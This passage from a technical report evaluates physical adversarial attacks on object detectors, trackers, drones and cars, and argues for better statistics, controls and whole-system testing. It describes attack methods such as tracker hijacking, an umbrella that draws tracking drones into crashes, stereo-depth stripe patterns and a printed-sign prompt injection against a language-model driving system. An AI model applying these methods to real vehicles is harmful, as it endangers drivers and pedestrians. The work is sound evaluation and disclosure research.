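| RT-DETR | 13.09 → 63.27 | 32.78 → 62.78 | 0.00 → 2.50 |

The pattern was much less effective on the real car than in simulation. It raised YOLOv5's miss rate by 30.7 percentage points in simulation and 13.1 in reality. For RT-DETR, the increase fell from 50.2 points to 2.5. RT-DETR was the most vulnerable of the three detectors in simulation but the least vulnerable outdoors, so a buyer who relied on the simulation to choose between them would have rejected the detector that best resisted the pattern on the real car.

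However, this is not a fair test of simulation in general. Di and colleagues had optimised the pattern for a different car and had to stretch, crop and enlarge it to fit the Peugeot, which probably weakened it. The simulated views were also harder even without the pattern, as YOLOv5 missed 29 per cent of the plain cars in simulation and only 4 per cent of the real ones. A fair test would render the same car from the same positions in the same sunlight, then compare the detector's output on each photograph with its output on the matching render.

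The results for the real car also show how noisy an outdoor test can be. Faster R-CNN and SSD both missed the car less often with the wrap on (10.4 per cent instead of 13.6 for Faster R-CNN, and 12.7 instead of 14.1 for SSD). The camouflage is unlikely to have made the car easier to detect. Di and colleagues took 394 photographs in total, and if about half showed the wrapped car, a difference of three points could easily be chance. The increase for YOLOv5 is too large to be chance, unless many of the photographs were near-duplicates.

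YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car in 7.6 per cent of the evening photographs, down from 17.0 per cent by day. Di and colleagues attribute the drop to the camera recording less of the pattern in weak light. This is plausible, but they report no evening results for the plain car, so a change in the camera's position could explain the drop equally well.

Until somebody publishes a closer match between simulated and real results, a simulator is best used for choosing which real trials to run. If a pattern works in the rendered scenes only from above, the tester can run the real trial from a rooftop instead of at ground level. Di and colleagues tested detectors on 26 drone pictures, where the car's roof fills most of the view and the wheels are hard to see, and got labels such as "snowboard", "bottle" and "cell phone". They give no miss rate for these pictures.

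### Two field trials

Some physical attacks keep their strength outside the computer. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that find drones by their radio signals. These systems turn the signals into an image of frequency against time, and an ordinary object detector draws boxes around the transmissions. The attacker broadcasts an extra signal that makes the detector miss one type of drone. This signal is designed to have at most a tenth of the power of the drone's own.

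They computed the attack signal on surrogate models with the same five designs as the target detectors, then broadcast it in an office. The table shows the lowest and highest miss rates among the five detectors for the attacked drone. A detector missed the drone if none of its boxes with a confidence of at least 0.4 had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the drone's signal.

| Distance from the antenna | Missed without the attack (%) | Missed under attack (%) |
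|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.4 to 3.9 | 71.5 to 100 |
| 5 m | 0.2 to 5.2 | 90.7 to 100 |
| 7 m | 1.3 to 9.6 | 87.5 to 100 |

Gazit and colleagues made the recordings in each pair, with and without the attack, one right after the other, which avoids the week-long gap in the car study. They also checked on a computer that random noise of the same power had almost no effect, so the signal's shape matters, not only its strength.

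The result is strong, but the test conditions were narrow. The drones were switched on but idle, at fixed distances, and Gazit and colleagues adjusted the transmitter so that the attack arrived at the same strength as in the digital tests. A flying drone would constantly change its distance and direction. A radio attack also involves no printing, cloth or viewing angle, so its success is no reason to expect the same from a printed shirt.

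In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) had volunteers wear a printed patch 24 centimetres square. They tested it at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, with the wearer facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side, and ran 20 trials for each of the nine combinations. They report high success rates throughout, with the best results at 1 to 1.5 metres.

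Yan and colleagues call 1.5 metres far range for surveillance, but a camera above a yard is usually several times farther away, where the patch would cover far fewer pixels. In describing these trials, they do not name a detector or mention a comparison with a plain square of the same size, which at half a metre covers a good part of the wearer.

### How much twenty trials can show

If a patch hides its wearer in 18 of 20 trials, the observed success rate is 90 per cent, but the true rate could be a good deal lower. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. The simplest textbook formula would give 77 to 103 per cent here, and no attack can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

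[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The table gives some results.

| Successes | Observed rate (%) | 95% Wilson interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100 | 21 to 100 |
| 14 of 20 | 70 | 48 to 85 |
| 18 of 20 | 90 | 70 to 97 |
| 20 of 20 | 100 | 84 to 100 |
| 180 of 200 | 90 | 85 to 93 |

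Twenty trials are enough to show that a patch often works, which may be all the owner of a yard camera needs to know. They are too few to rank two patches that succeed 18 and 14 times, or to support fine comparisons between positions. If the patch in the pedestrian study had a true success rate of 90 per cent everywhere, chance would typically move each of the nine results up or down by about 7 percentage points. Yan and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so their finding that the patch works best at 1 to 1.5 metres may be due to chance.

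Video makes it tempting to count frames instead of trials. A ten-second walk at 30 frames per second gives 300 frames, but if the detector misses somebody in one frame, it will probably miss him in the next, because almost nothing has changed. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

Effective sample size = total frames ÷ [1 + (m − 1)r]

Here m is the number of frames per walk and r is the correlation between two frames of the same walk, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Twenty walks give 6,000 frames. If r is 0.5, these provide as much information as about 40 independent observations. With a 90 per cent success rate, the interval is 77 to 96 per cent, whereas a tester who treated all the frames as independent would report 89 to 91 per cent.

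The same caution applies to the stop signs in the ShapeShifter drives. Faster R-CNN recognised one of them in 0 of 445 frames. If the frames were independent, the true recognition rate would almost certainly be below 1 per cent. But they all came from driving towards one sign in one car park, so they show that the attack worked there but not how often it would work at other junctions. The simplest remedy is for the tester to count each walk or drive as one trial and set the rule for success beforehand.

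Two hundred walks by the same person in the same shirt on the same afternoon give a precise result, but only for those conditions. A tester with time for just 20 walks learns more by spreading them over several wearers, days and prints.

### Swearingen's car wrap and clothing

In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, presented a project called noRecognition at the Def Con conference in Las Vegas. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), he and the YouTube channel Donut Media had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and driven it past a Flock camera, which reads number plates and identifies vehicles. He said that they had proved the pattern effective, and that his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source algorithms he had tested.

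The later video of the car test shows a weaker effect. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90 per cent confidence. With the body wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which makes the car hard to drive.

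This agrees with the Peugeot study, in which Di and colleagues found that bare windows and wheels sometimes helped detectors recognise the car. Covering the windows may have caused most of the effect, because a Yaris without visible windows looks less like a car whatever its colour. Carscoops mentions no test with plain film over the same area.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the confidence threshold. Swearingen says that the camera saves a picture only if its confidence is at least 75 per cent. In one of Di and colleagues' photographs, the wrap lowered a detector's confidence from 0.90 to 0.74. They counted this as a failed attack because their threshold was 0.25, but it would be a success with a threshold of 0.75. The 75 per cent figure is Swearingen's own, so a tester should confirm it before relying on it.

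The claim about 11 algorithms does not support the car test. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blog summary of the project's research page, lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition models. None is specifically a vehicle detector. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) takes the claim to mean that the patterns can fool Flock cameras, Axon body cameras and devices running Clearview AI. That would not follow even if a product used one of the 11 designs, because different weights or image processing can make an attack fail.

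No single pattern defeats all 11 models either. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen says that he has beaten every model he has tested but is still looking for a single pattern that works on many at once. A person can wear only one shirt at a time and does not know which model the camera uses. The article reports 31.7 million tests, all digital. With that many tests, the search is likely to find patterns that work in simulation, but the tests do not measure the effects of printing or folds in the fabric.

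In the one result for which the blog gives a denominator, a detector that the project had extracted from a commercial camera missed the wearer in 148 of 240 simulated tests, or 61.7 per cent. The Wilson interval would be 55 to 68 per cent if the tests were independent, but views of the same simulated person are not independent. The project compares its patterns with a solid black garment of the same size, which is the right control and one that several academic studies lack. But the blog gives no result for the black garment in this test, so the contribution of the pattern is unknown.

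No independent test of the wrap or the clothing appears to have been published by early October 2026. Donut Media helped to wrap the car, so its video does not count as one. volny.centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, a Czech article from before the video, noted that the project had released neither raw logs nor an outside audit. To judge the car wrap, a reader would need:

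- at least 20 passes each with the plain car, the patterned wrap and a plain wrap over the same area, in random order
- the camera's own log of every pass, including whether it read the number plate
- the confidence threshold, confirmed from the camera's settings
- the speed, distance, angle and light for each pass
- a repeat on a second camera by somebody with no stake in the result

If the wrap hid the car every time, 35 passes would be enough to put the lower end of the Wilson interval at 90 per cent. The equivalent test for the clothing needs people walking in printed garments and a separate result for each pattern on each of the 11 models.

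Security writer Bruce Schneier took a similar view of clothing sold to confuse face recognition, writing that "without serious testing, there is no reason to trust the technology" (*Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, 2026). A buyer who believes that the cameras cannot detect him risks more than the price of a sweatshirt, because he may go somewhere he would otherwise have avoided.

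### Weckert's shirt

Simon Weckert, a digital artist in Berlin, designed a Hawaiian shirt called Digital Camouflage. PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You're Not Human* reports that he used an AI system to generate designs by trial and error and tested the shirt on YOLO. Weckert says that strong colour changes dominate the network's early layers and overlapping shapes break up the outline of the body, so the detector no longer combines the parts into a person.

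The article gives no success rate, number of trials, distance or version of YOLO. The version could decide the result, since the wrap on the Peugeot raised the miss rate by 13.1 points on YOLOv5 but by only 3.0 on YOLO11. It is also unclear whether Weckert tested the shirt on the same model that guided its design. If he did, its success would be weak evidence that it works against other cameras. His explanation of why the pattern works may be right, but the article describes no experiment that tests it.

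The obvious control is an ordinary Hawaiian shirt, which also has bright colours and overlapping shapes. The same person could walk past the camera 20 times each in the shirt with the computed pattern, the Hawaiian shirt and a plain white shirt, alternating between them. If YOLO missed the wearer as often in the Hawaiian shirt, the computed pattern would have added nothing. No such comparison appears to have been published, and there seems to be no independent test of the shirt with the computed pattern either.

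## Testing the whole system, not only the detector

A system fails when it does the wrong thing, such as when a car crosses the stop line, a drone flies into the person it is following, or an alarm stays silent. Most robustness tests instead count detector errors, meaning wrong lists of boxes, even though the owner has to answer for system failures. Many of these errors don't change what the system does, and the system can fail even when the detector makes very few.

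### From a missed sign to the brakes

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second) with a camera that records 20 frames a second. The distance it needs to stop is

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

With hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 15 metres to stop. If the detector can first detect the sign at 45 metres, the car has 30 metres, or about 45 frames, in which to register it. With gentler braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, the car needs 26.5 metres to stop and has only about 28 frames. If it registers the sign any later, it cannot stop at the line.

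| Stage after the detector | How it can absorb a missed sign | How it can make things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking, which links boxes from frame to frame | Carries the sign through short gaps | Discards a sign that appears in too few frames, or follows a false box |
| Memory of signs | Keeps one early detection until the car has passed the sign | Keeps a false sign just as long |
| Other sensors and maps | A map may list the sign, and a radar may register crossing traffic | The map may be out of date, and a wrong distance can turn a correct box into a false alarm |
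| Planning | Slows down for the junction anyway | Assumes that the car has priority and keeps its speed |
| Braking | Brakes hard to make up for a late detection | Brakes hard for nothing, in front of a lorry |

Other sensors help more against collisions than against missed signs. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) notes that if somebody covers a stop sign, a self-driving car will still sense cross traffic and brake. On an empty road, it may drive straight through.

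### Three detections in ten frames

Suppose an attack makes the detector miss the sign in 80 per cent of frames, and the tracker registers a sign after at least 3 detections in 10 frames. If each frame fails independently of the others, the chance that the tracker registers the sign is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − (10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹) − (45 × 0.2² × 0.8⁸) ≈ 0.32

The three subtracted terms are the chances of exactly 0, 1 and 2 detections. An 80 per cent miss rate therefore becomes a 68 per cent miss rate after tracking. But the car's 45 frames contain four separate blocks of ten, so the chance of registering the sign in at least one of them is 1 − 0.68⁴, or about 79 per cent.

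A detector's misses on real frames are correlated, because low sun or a well-made pattern affects a whole approach. The table shows three detectors that each miss 80 per cent of frames on average.

| Pattern of misses | Registered in one block of ten frames (%) | Registered in at least one of four blocks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame fails independently | 32 | 79 |
| Half of all approaches: 60% of frames missed; the other half: all missed | 42 | 50 |
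| One approach in five: no frames missed; the others: all missed | 20 | 20 |

Correlation can raise or lower the chance within a single block, but over the whole approach it greatly helps the attacker in this example. The timing of the misses matters too, because a detector that finds the sign only in the last few metres may also miss 80 per cent of frames. Its tracker will always register the sign, but too late.

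The tracker's rules for registering and dropping objects matter as much as the detector's miss rate. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019), Jia, Lu and colleagues studied a common type of tracker with settings recommended for 30 frames a second. It registers an object after 6 detections in a row and drops it after 60 misses in a row. If the detector misses the object in 80 per cent of frames, and each miss is independent, the chance of 6 straight detections within ten frames is about 1 in 3,700. Once the tracker has registered the object, the chance that the detector misses it in all of the next 60 frames is about 1 in 650,000. At this miss rate, the attack's success therefore depends almost entirely on whether it starts before the tracker registers the object.

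Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack must succeed in over 98 per cent of frames to erase a tracked object. They say no earlier attack had come close to that rate. This seems too dismissive of ShapeShifter, one of the attacks they cite, since Faster R-CNN did not recognise one of its signs in any of 445 frames.

### Stop signs in a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published stop-sign attacks would make a car run the sign. They printed the altered signs, put them up at the roadside, filmed them from the car's path at distances of 45 to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector missed them in each distance band. They then ran a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software, and standard speed and steering controllers, randomly deleting stop-sign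 detections at the measured rates.

None of the attacks caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour, although the strongest, RP2 by Eykholt and colleagues, had a success rate of 71.2 per cent against YOLOv2. The detectors still found the signs often enough before the braking point. Under the SIB attack, for example, YOLOv3 found the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car at 30 miles an hour has to brake.

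The 71.2 per cent exaggerates the attack's effect because it is an average over nine distance bands, and YOLOv2 never detected even the unaltered sign in the five bands beyond 20 metres. Scored the same way, the unaltered sign would have an "attack success rate" of 66.4 per cent. Much of the apparent gap between detector and system comes from the lack of a baseline for the unaltered sign.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the moving car. Earlier attacks were optimised on all apparent sizes of the sign equally often, but an approaching car spends most of its time far away, where the sign looks small. At constant speed, the time the sign spends near a given size in pixels is inversely proportional to the square of that size, so the camera records it near 40 pixels four times as often as near 80. The new attacks used this distribution and concentrated on distances between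 the braking point and the point where the detector first finds the sign.

| Attack and speed | Frames missed, before and after redesign (%) | Runs with a violation, before and after redesign (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2, 25 mph | 71.2 → 87.8 | 0 → 100 |
| FTE on YOLOv3, 30 mph | 53.3 → 70.4 | 0 → 100 |
| FTE on YOLOv5, 30 mph | 41.0 → 62.3 | 0 → 80 |

The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 makes the detector miss objects in fewer frames overall than the original attack on YOLOv2, yet it causes violations in most runs because the misses occur at distances where a miss can lead to a violation. At 20 to 25 metres, the redesign raised the attack's success rate from 11.8 to 93.4 per cent.

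The finding that the original attacks had no effect also depends on how hard the car brakes. In a test at 35 miles an hour, the original FTE attack caused no violations when the car braked at 6 metres per second squared. When the car braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, the attack caused violations in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50 per cent with those of Autoware, another driving package. Each result comes from only ten runs, and deleting frames at random makes long gaps rarer than they would be on a road.

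The finding also does not extend to pedestrians. In simulated runs at 35 miles an hour, an existing adversarial T-shirt, unmodified, led to collisions 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the detector. Wang and colleagues give no collision rate for an ordinary shirt, so the pattern may not have caused all of these collisions.

### Four cars on a car-park roof

The best evidence on commercial products comes from largely the same group. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent cars from brands that sell well in the US. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed-limit signs, giving five combinations. They tried RP2, SIB and FTE on each combination, using patterns computed on each of two surrogates, for a total of 30 tests. In each test, they drove past the sign three times at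 5 miles an hour and checked whether the dashboard displayed the sign when the driver needed it.

All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. In 28 of the 30 tests, they also displayed the altered sign every time. In the other two, both of which tested stop-sign recognition in the car labelled C2, the attack hid the sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent reported in the original papers for transfer to other models.

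The earlier transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8 per cent, but failed against every car, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9 per cent, and produced one of the two successes. Three runs per test leave much uncertainty, since the Wilson interval for 0 successes in 3 runs extends to 56 per cent. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims consistent success against a commercial system in real driving, so C2 is not the only reported case.

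Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs helps explain the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach, because one short lapse is enough for the car to store the sign.

However, memory cannot be the whole explanation. C2 has this memory and still missed the altered stop signs, while C1, the only car without it, recognised the stop sign under all six attacks. The cars may use different detectors, or their makers may have tuned them differently for each kind of sign.

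Memory has the opposite effect on false signs, which need to fool the car only once. Suppose the approach contains five periods, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and the outcomes are independent:

- An attack that hides a real sign in each period with a probability of 80 per cent succeeds overall with a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent.
- An attack that creates a false sign in each period with a probability of only 20 per cent succeeds overall with a probability of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

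Wang and colleagues used this reasoning to define two new success rates, one for hiding signs and one for creating them. On six open models they had not used to make the patterns, SIB scored 12.4 per cent for hiding a stop sign and 64.2 per cent for creating one. But on the real cars they tested only hiding attacks, not creating attacks, which memory should make easier.

Their measure for hiding suits a dashboard display better than a car that has to stop by itself. It counts the attack as a failure even if the car detects the sign only 8 metres away, which is too late to stop from 30 miles an hour. SIB's success rates against YOLOv3, from the nearest 5-metre band to the farthest, were 84.6, 56.6, 82.0, 99.2, 100 and 100 per cent. Multiplying all six gives an overall success rate of 39 per cent, but multiplying only the rates for the three bands beyond the 15-metre braking distance gives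 99 per cent.

### Attacks on the parts around the detector

Trackers protect against missed frames, but an attacker can turn them against the car. A tracker predicts where each object will be in the next frame from its estimated speed, then matches the prediction to the nearest suitable box. Jia and colleagues exploited this in three steps:

1. For one or more frames, the attack erases the box around the car ahead and creates a similar box slightly to one side.
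2. The tracker matches the false box to the car and concludes that the car is moving sideways.
3. When the attack stops and the true box returns, it no longer matches the prediction. The tracker follows a car that does not exist for up to 60 frames (2 seconds) and ignores the real one for 6 frames (0.2 seconds).

They tested this on 20 driving clips. In half, the attack was meant to make a parked car seem to pull out, and in the other half to make a car ahead seem to move aside. Attacking three frames in a row succeeded nearly every time, whereas erasing the box for three frames succeeded at most 25 per cent of the time. In a three-second clip, three bad frames out of 90 are an error rate of 3.3 per cent, which would look excellent in a detector test. The experiment was digital, however, so it did not require a printed pattern that works in exactly three frames.

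In *FlyTrap* (2025), Xie, Fakih and colleagues tested a physical attack on drones that follow a person and judge the distance from the size of the bounding box around him. They printed an umbrella with a pattern that makes the box shrink. If a drone is set to stay 10 metres away and the box shrinks to half its proper height, the drone behaves as if the person were 20 metres away and flies closer. If the box stays at half height, the drone will stop 5 metres from him.

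When Xie and colleagues had full knowledge of the tracking model, the umbrella pulled a drone they had built close enough to catch or crash in every trial. They also attacked three commercial drones (the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1) without knowing their tracking models, and demonstrated captures and crashes. The practical attack success rate proposed by Cao and colleagues counts any box touching the person as a detection, so every frame of such an attack would count as a failure for the attacker.

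Some attacks leave the boxes entirely correct. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and calculates distance from how far an object shifts between them:

distance = focal length × gap between the lenses ÷ shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.12 metres between the two cameras, a shift of 12 pixels between their pictures means the object is 10 metres away. If the object has vertical stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, however, the pictures match almost equally well at shifts of 8 and 16 pixels, which mean 15 and 7.5 metres.

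Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, exploited this ambiguity with simple repeating patterns that require no machine learning. The patterns made the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, place obstacles up to 20 metres too far away or 12 metres too close. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Ordinary objects, such as a striped fence, can cause the same errors without an attacker.

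*DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a patch with a simple repeated pattern barely changed the estimated distance, which was 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7 metres. The spacing of the pattern, the size of the patch and the depth model may all affect whether a pattern works, so a tester should try several spacings before declaring a camera safe.

A car that uses a language model to plan can also make a wrong decision when its detections are correct. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes an attack that puts commands such as "Turn left" on a sign. The attack succeeded in 81.8 per cent of tests on the research system DriveLM, and in some cases the system still recognised the pedestrians crossing the road. Ismail cautions that this is not necessarily a danger to existing cars.

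### Do detector tests overstate the danger?

The car tests and the simulation both show that tracking, memory and timing can defeat attacks that look strong frame by frame, and they often defeat attacks that hide a stop sign. Neither result justifies the old conclusion that laboratory attacks do not matter in practice. Two attacks fooled C2 every time, and the redesigned simulation attacks show that an existing pattern may fail more because of its design than because the car is robust.

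Detector tests can miss most or all of the danger from false signs, shifted boxes and wrong distances, so no fixed factor can convert a detector's miss rate into a system's failure rate. I would still run the detector test first, because it takes little effort and finds weaknesses early, but I would not use it to approve a product for release.

### What limits outside testers

Outside testers usually lack the weights of a commercial product, so they have to compute attacks on surrogate models. If an attack fails, they cannot tell whether the detector resisted it or a later stage kept the detector's error from affecting the output. Wang and colleagues could not establish why C2 was so vulnerable, or why the attacks on it worked with stop signs but not with speed-limit signs.

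Time also limits the number of runs. Three runs for each of 14 signs took more than two hours per car. At that pace, thirty runs per sign would take over 20 hours, and the light would change completely during the test.

A software update can change the product without the tester's knowledge. If an attack works in March and fails in June, the cause may be new software, different light or a new print of the attack pattern. Testers should record the date and software version, block updates during the test if they can, and repeat the trial with the unaltered sign on each visit.

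The legal risk depends on the country and the method. Driving a rented car past a printed sign on private land, with the owner's permission, is fairly safe legally. Extracting the detector's weights may breach a licence or a law against bypassing copy protection. Altering a sign on a public road can endanger people and is generally an offence.

Testers who find a weakness normally tell the maker before they publish, to give it time to fix the product. Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars. Under their agreement with the companies, they published a list of five models without revealing which four they had tested or which one was C2. This protects drivers from copycat attacks, but buyers cannot avoid the vulnerable car, and other researchers cannot check whether its maker has fixed it. Naming the model once it is fixed, or after a set deadline, would serve buyers better.

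### What only the maker can easily test

The maker can compute attacks on the real weights and read the output of every stage. For each run, it should log the boxes, the tracks, the stored signs, the estimated distances, the planner's decision and the brake command. If the car stops despite an attack, the log shows which stage prevented the failure and how narrowly.

The attack team can also test the later stages without an adversarial pattern by deleting boxes from recorded or simulated drives. The team removes the stop sign's box from consecutive frames, starting at different distances, and finds the shortest gap that makes the car cross the line. If 12 frames are enough at 25 metres, a pattern has to work for 0.6 seconds at that distance. The same method works for adding false signs, shifting boxes and changing distances. Deleting boxes from runs of frames as well as at random would avoid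 the main weakness of the 2023 simulation.

The maker should then repeat the worst cases with a real car on a closed track, at normal speeds and with the release version of the software. Every attacked run needs a matching run without the attack. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), which tested a depth attack on Apollo, includes such a control, in which Apollo slowed down and changed lanes with an ordinary car ahead.

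Makers tend to test the attacks they already know, and they have a reason to stop once the product passes. They could lend outside testers a car with full logs and software that stays the same during testing. This would remove much of the guesswork from the testers' results without giving them the detector's weights.

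## How to report results so that studies can be compared

Suppose a carmaker lends a car with an object detector to two outside teams. One reports that its attack on the detector succeeded in 40 per cent of trials, and the other reports 60 per cent. These numbers show which attack is stronger only if they are comparable. Two results are comparable when everything except the thing under study is the same, or when a reader can correct for the differences.

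If two studies use different denominators for the success rate, a reader who has the counts can recalculate both rates on the same base. But calculation cannot correct for a different detector, attack or set of photographs, so someone has to run the test again under common conditions.

### Three attacks that nobody can rank

Winter and colleagues collected the test conditions from the papers that introduced recent attacks. The table shows three of them.

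| Attack | Goal | What the attacker changes | Score in the original paper | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | Mislabelling | The whole image, with a limit on the largest change to any pixel | Success rate | COCO, VOC 2007 |
| ASC | Vanishing | A few pixels, with a limit on their number | Success rate | COCO and two driving datasets |
| T-SEA | Vanishing | A patch on each object, with no measure of visibility | Average precision for "person" | Three sets of pictures of people |

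EBAD and ASC both report a success rate on COCO, but EBAD counts a false label as a success, while ASC counts a missing box. ASC and T-SEA both hide objects, but T-SEA reports average precision, which measures what the detector still finds. A stronger attack therefore lowers the score in T-SEA and raises it in ASC.

Results may not be comparable even when studies name the same detectors and datasets. All three papers include YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and SSD, but the TOG results showed that two implementations of YOLOv3 can differ by more than 50 points under the same attack images. Studies that name the same dataset may also test on different images from it. The OSFD paper, for example, used a sample of only 2,000 images from VOC 2012.

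Nguyen and colleagues add that papers differ in how many queries they allow and in whether they attack every class or only one. They blame missing code and incompatible software for the shortage of independent comparisons. Of the four earlier evaluations they list, only one released its software.

### What two shared benchmarks hold fixed

A shared benchmark solves part of this problem by running many tests under the same conditions. Winter and colleagues designed their benchmark mainly to compare attacks, while DetecBench, the object-detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), mainly compares detectors.

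| | Winter and colleagues | DetecBench |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 7 | 61 |
| Training and test images | COCO for training, VOC 2007 for testing | COCO for both, except for two detectors trained on VOC |
| Attacks | Four made for detectors: EBAD, CAA, OSFD and Phantom Sponges | Three general ones: FGSM, BIM and PGD |
| Strength | Default settings of each attack, plus other values of ε for EBAD and CAA | At most 8 levels out of 255, and up to 20 steps |
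| Attacker's knowledge | White-box on three detectors, transfer to the rest | White-box |
| Left out | Patches, physical attacks, attacks made only to hide objects | Patches, physical attacks, transfer, attacks made for detectors |

Winter and colleagues left out physical attacks because printing, lighting and camera angle are hard to reproduce. PADetBench partly fills this gap by using rendered scenes. Winter and colleagues also left out vanishing attacks, which make a detector miss objects, but only because they required public code and found no recent whole-image vanishing attack that had any. Their benchmark therefore provides little information about missed detections, the most dangerous failure for a pedestrian.

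DetecBench covers a much wider range of models, from Faster R-CNN to recent detectors trained on images and text. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, changes the image in a single step. BIM repeats that step, and PGD does the same from a random starting point. The benchmark's summary score, the "reliability measure", is the lower of a model's mAP after 20 steps of BIM and its mAP after 20 steps of PGD.

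The main finding is that detectors with higher clean accuracy also cope better with blur, noise and bad weather, but not reliably with attacks. The paper calls the link between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack weakly positive in one passage and absent in another. Detectors with transformer backbones do slightly better under attack and clearly better in bad image conditions. The number of parameters matters only moderately.

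Under FGSM, by contrast, accuracy rose with clean accuracy for most of the detectors. A tester who had run only FGSM might have concluded that the most accurate detector is also the safest. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on FGSM alone, because its inventors never intended it as a strong test.

They also advise against running several nearly identical attacks, such as BIM and PGD. In DetecBench's code, these two differ only in whether the random start is switched on, so the lower of their two scores is hardly more informative than either score alone.

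Even when every model faces the same attack budget and number of steps, the attack may suit some models better than others. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* also tests segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. After 20 steps of PGD, one of these models, Mask2Former, seemed slightly more robust than the others. The team then ran 40 steps with a quarter of the budget, and Mask2Former scored 0.35 per cent, against 3.8 per cent for SegFormer. They concluded that Mask2Former had seemed more robust only because it was harder to attack. The same effect may explain the rank of some of the 61 detectors, although the attacks on detectors seemed to level off after about 10 steps.

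### What a benchmark cannot tell an owner

The owner of the yard camera can use these benchmarks to choose a design and decide which attacks to try first. He cannot get a miss rate for his camera from them, because the camera has its own weights, confidence threshold and image processing, and it films people at night. An mAP over the 80 COCO classes also includes objects he does not need to detect, such as giraffes.

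A public benchmark becomes less useful once makers tune their detectors to it. When Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on Phantom Sponges images, its mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 74.1 per cent on clean images, 73.0 under the Phantom Sponges attack and 27.3 under another attack, OSFD. If the benchmark contained only Phantom Sponges, the detector's maker could truthfully report that attacks lowered its mAP by about one point.

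Choosing the best of many versions has a similar effect, even if no version is better than the others. Suppose a maker trains 20 versions, and an attack has a true success rate of 50 per cent at hiding people from each one. The maker tests each version on 100 people. Chance moves each result by about 5 points, so if the errors are independent, the best-looking version will show an attack success rate of about 41 per cent on average. To avoid this bias, the maker can set aside one attack and one set of images, and use them only once, after choosing a version.

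### A checklist from image classification

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues includes a checklist for researchers who test defences. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient", since a useless defence could pass all of them and some of the strongest defences do not. They included each item because it would have exposed a mistake in some published test.

This report has already discussed several items, such as a precise threat model, adaptive attacks, and a curve of attack success against budget. The table lists some of the others, adapted to detectors.

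| Check | Why it helps | What changes for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | If success rises, the attack had not finished | Count hidden or false objects, because the loss can keep rising after the boxes stop changing |
| Allow a very large change | Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing | mAP should fall almost to zero, because a detector has to guess positions as well as labels |
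| Run an attack that uses no gradients | If it beats the gradient attack, the gradients are probably misleading | An attacker who sees only the final boxes gets less feedback and needs more queries |
| Attack the undefended version | If the attack fails here too, the attack is probably faulty | Keep the same thresholds and image size |
| Measure what a defence rejects on clean inputs | A defence that rejects everything is useless | Count rejected frames per hour of ordinary video |

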